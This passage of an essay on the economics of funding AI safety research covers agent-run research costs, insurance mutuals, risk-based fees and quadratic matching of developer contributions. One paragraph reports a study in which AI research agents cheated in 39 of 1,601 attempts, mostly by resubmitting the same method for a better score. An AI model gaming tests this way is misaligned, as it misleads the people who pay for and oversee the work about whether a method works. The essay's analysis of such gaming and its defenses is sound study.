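| 0 to 100 | 39% | 14% | 59.1 | 86.7 |
| 0 to 20 | 6% | 56% | 101.3 | 113.3 |

Developers would repeat each other's work more often, but the wasted money would matter less. A funder facing one outside provider refused 40% of worthwhile purchases when costs ranged up to 100. If costs ranged from 0 to 20, it would offer 20 and always get the result.

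Outsiders could also estimate costs more easily. The hourly price of using a public model is published, whereas nobody outside a company can judge how long its best researcher will take. But a developer may use a better model that it hasn't released, and only the developer knows what else it could have done with the computing power. The experiment on Claude Opus 4.8 also needed an early version of the model that outsiders don't have. As labor becomes cheaper, access may become the main private cost of work on frontier systems.

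When attempts are cheap, it is harder for a funder to tell whether it is paying for a method that works. Suppose a useless method passes a test by luck 1% of the time. A provider that tries 150 useless methods has a 78% chance of getting at least one pass, and it can hide the failures from the funder. A second, independent test would reject the passing method 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score. A funder that pays for results should therefore keep some tests secret and pay only for methods that pass them.

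Using AI agents to develop safety methods works only when researchers have a test for the failure they want to fix. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that researchers can already measure, and note that human judges may miss an agent's errors in more open-ended work. They also warn that alignment research could progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. If agents make methods cheap, reliable tests for dangerous behaviors may become the scarce shared good. People would still have to build these tests and update them for each generation of models, and funders know little about what that costs.

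Sharing findings seems to make the agents more productive. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, agents that could read each other's findings closed 23.3% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), compared with 17.1% for agents that couldn't. Each version was run only once, so the difference could be chance. If it holds up, developers that keep their agents' failed attempts secret are withholding something useful, and publishing a log of those attempts takes little effort.

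### Research paid for by insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes requiring a few frontier developers to insure themselves against specific catastrophes, for at least about $2 billion each. A developer couldn't meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary. The government would encourage developers to form a jointly owned mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry form a joint insurer if they didn't. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI risks, but it didn't fund the research.

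The proposal calls for a single insurer partly because of free-riding. If one of several competing insurers paid for research that made AI safer, the others could offer the same customers cheaper policies. A monopoly insurer would keep more of the benefit. The model is the American nuclear industry after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Plant owners created an institute that inspects plants and does research, and only members of the institute can buy insurance from the industry's mutual. Another insurer had covered the industry before the accident, so insurance alone wasn't enough.

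Compulsory membership would solve one of the two problems that private costs create. In the running example, A and B needed a subsidy of 18.7 when each could refuse to join and still expect 36 from the other's work. If neither can refuse, the expected-externality payments achieve the first best without outside money. A developer with a cost of 100 then expects 26.7, less than the 36 it could expect by refusing, so it has to be compelled to join.

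A mutual would still face the other problem, getting members to report their costs honestly, but it would have some advantages over an ordinary buyer. Developers could lend it engineers who know what such work usually takes. If the mutual overpays a member, the money stays among its owners, so it has less reason than an outside insurer to refuse expensive projects. Members that aren't being paid may still oppose those projects when they vote on the budget.

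A bigger weakness is that an insurer gains only from preventing losses it would have to pay for. Research that reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to society. An insurer whose policy pays at most $2 billion would save only $20 million on average, so it would not fund the research if it cost $50 million. Raising the policy's limit would narrow the gap, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that ordinary insurers will stop offering cover much above $500 million.

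The insurer would also have little interest in new kinds of AI that its customers don't yet sell. If courts judge developers by their industry's normal practice, the insurer might even oppose research that raised the standard, because its customers would then be liable more often. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore favors strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Insurance looks most promising for improving known safety methods and spreading them among developers, while exploratory research would probably still need grants.

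### Matching what developers contribute

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover AI disasters too large for any private insurer and charge developers a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on the estimated risk, and some of the money would go to shared safety research.

To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. It pays people more when their answer is more common than the group had predicted. In theory, each person then does best by answering honestly, if enough of the others are honest. Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees, so the government could leave out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee, and make sure that most respondents were independent.

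The fee could encourage research even before the government spent any of it. Suppose a new safety method lowers the experts' estimates enough to cut the fees of A and B by 20 each. The result is then worth 80 to each developer instead of 60. If they decide once and without payment, the chance that nobody does the research falls from 39% to 31%. The lower fee gives developers a share of the public benefit, but only if the experts notice the method and believe in it.

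The government would then match developers' contributions to research projects. Under the rule that Trout recommends, called quadratic financing, a project that receives contributions x₁, x₂ and so on gets a total of

(√x₁ + √x₂ + …)²

If one developer gives 10, the project gets 10. If two each give 10, it gets 40, and the government pays the extra 20. If five each give 10, it gets 250. Support from many developers suggests that many will benefit, and free-riding is most serious when many benefit. In the standard theory, this formula gives contributors an incentive to fund the efficient amount of a public good.

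That theory concerns how much people value the research, and assumes that money buys it at a known cost. When only the provider knows its cost, matching can make overcharging easier. Suppose only one provider can do the research, which A and B each value at 60. Without matching, the provider can charge at most 120. With matching, A and B each pay only a quarter of the price, so the provider could ask for almost 240 and both might still agree. The other half would come from fees that developers had already paid. The price would then be almost twice what the research was worth to A and B, even if the provider's own cost was 40.

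Developers can also be providers under the proposal. If A gives 60 to its own project, it gets the money back. If B then adds 10, the project receives 119, of which 49 is public money. Trout mentions the related dangers of developers funding each other's projects to attract more matching money, or one developer posing as several, and recommends basic defenses against both. He also acknowledges that the survey method and the matching rule need more testing.

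The matching rule would work better if providers had to compete on price first. With two outside providers and no reserve price, the average price in the earlier auction was 66.7. Under matching, each developer would pay 16.7 of that and the fund would pay 33.3. Developers' contributions would show which research they wanted, and the auction would identify the cheaper provider. When only one provider can do the work, the fund could set a maximum price, but it would then sometimes refuse research worth doing, as a single funder does.
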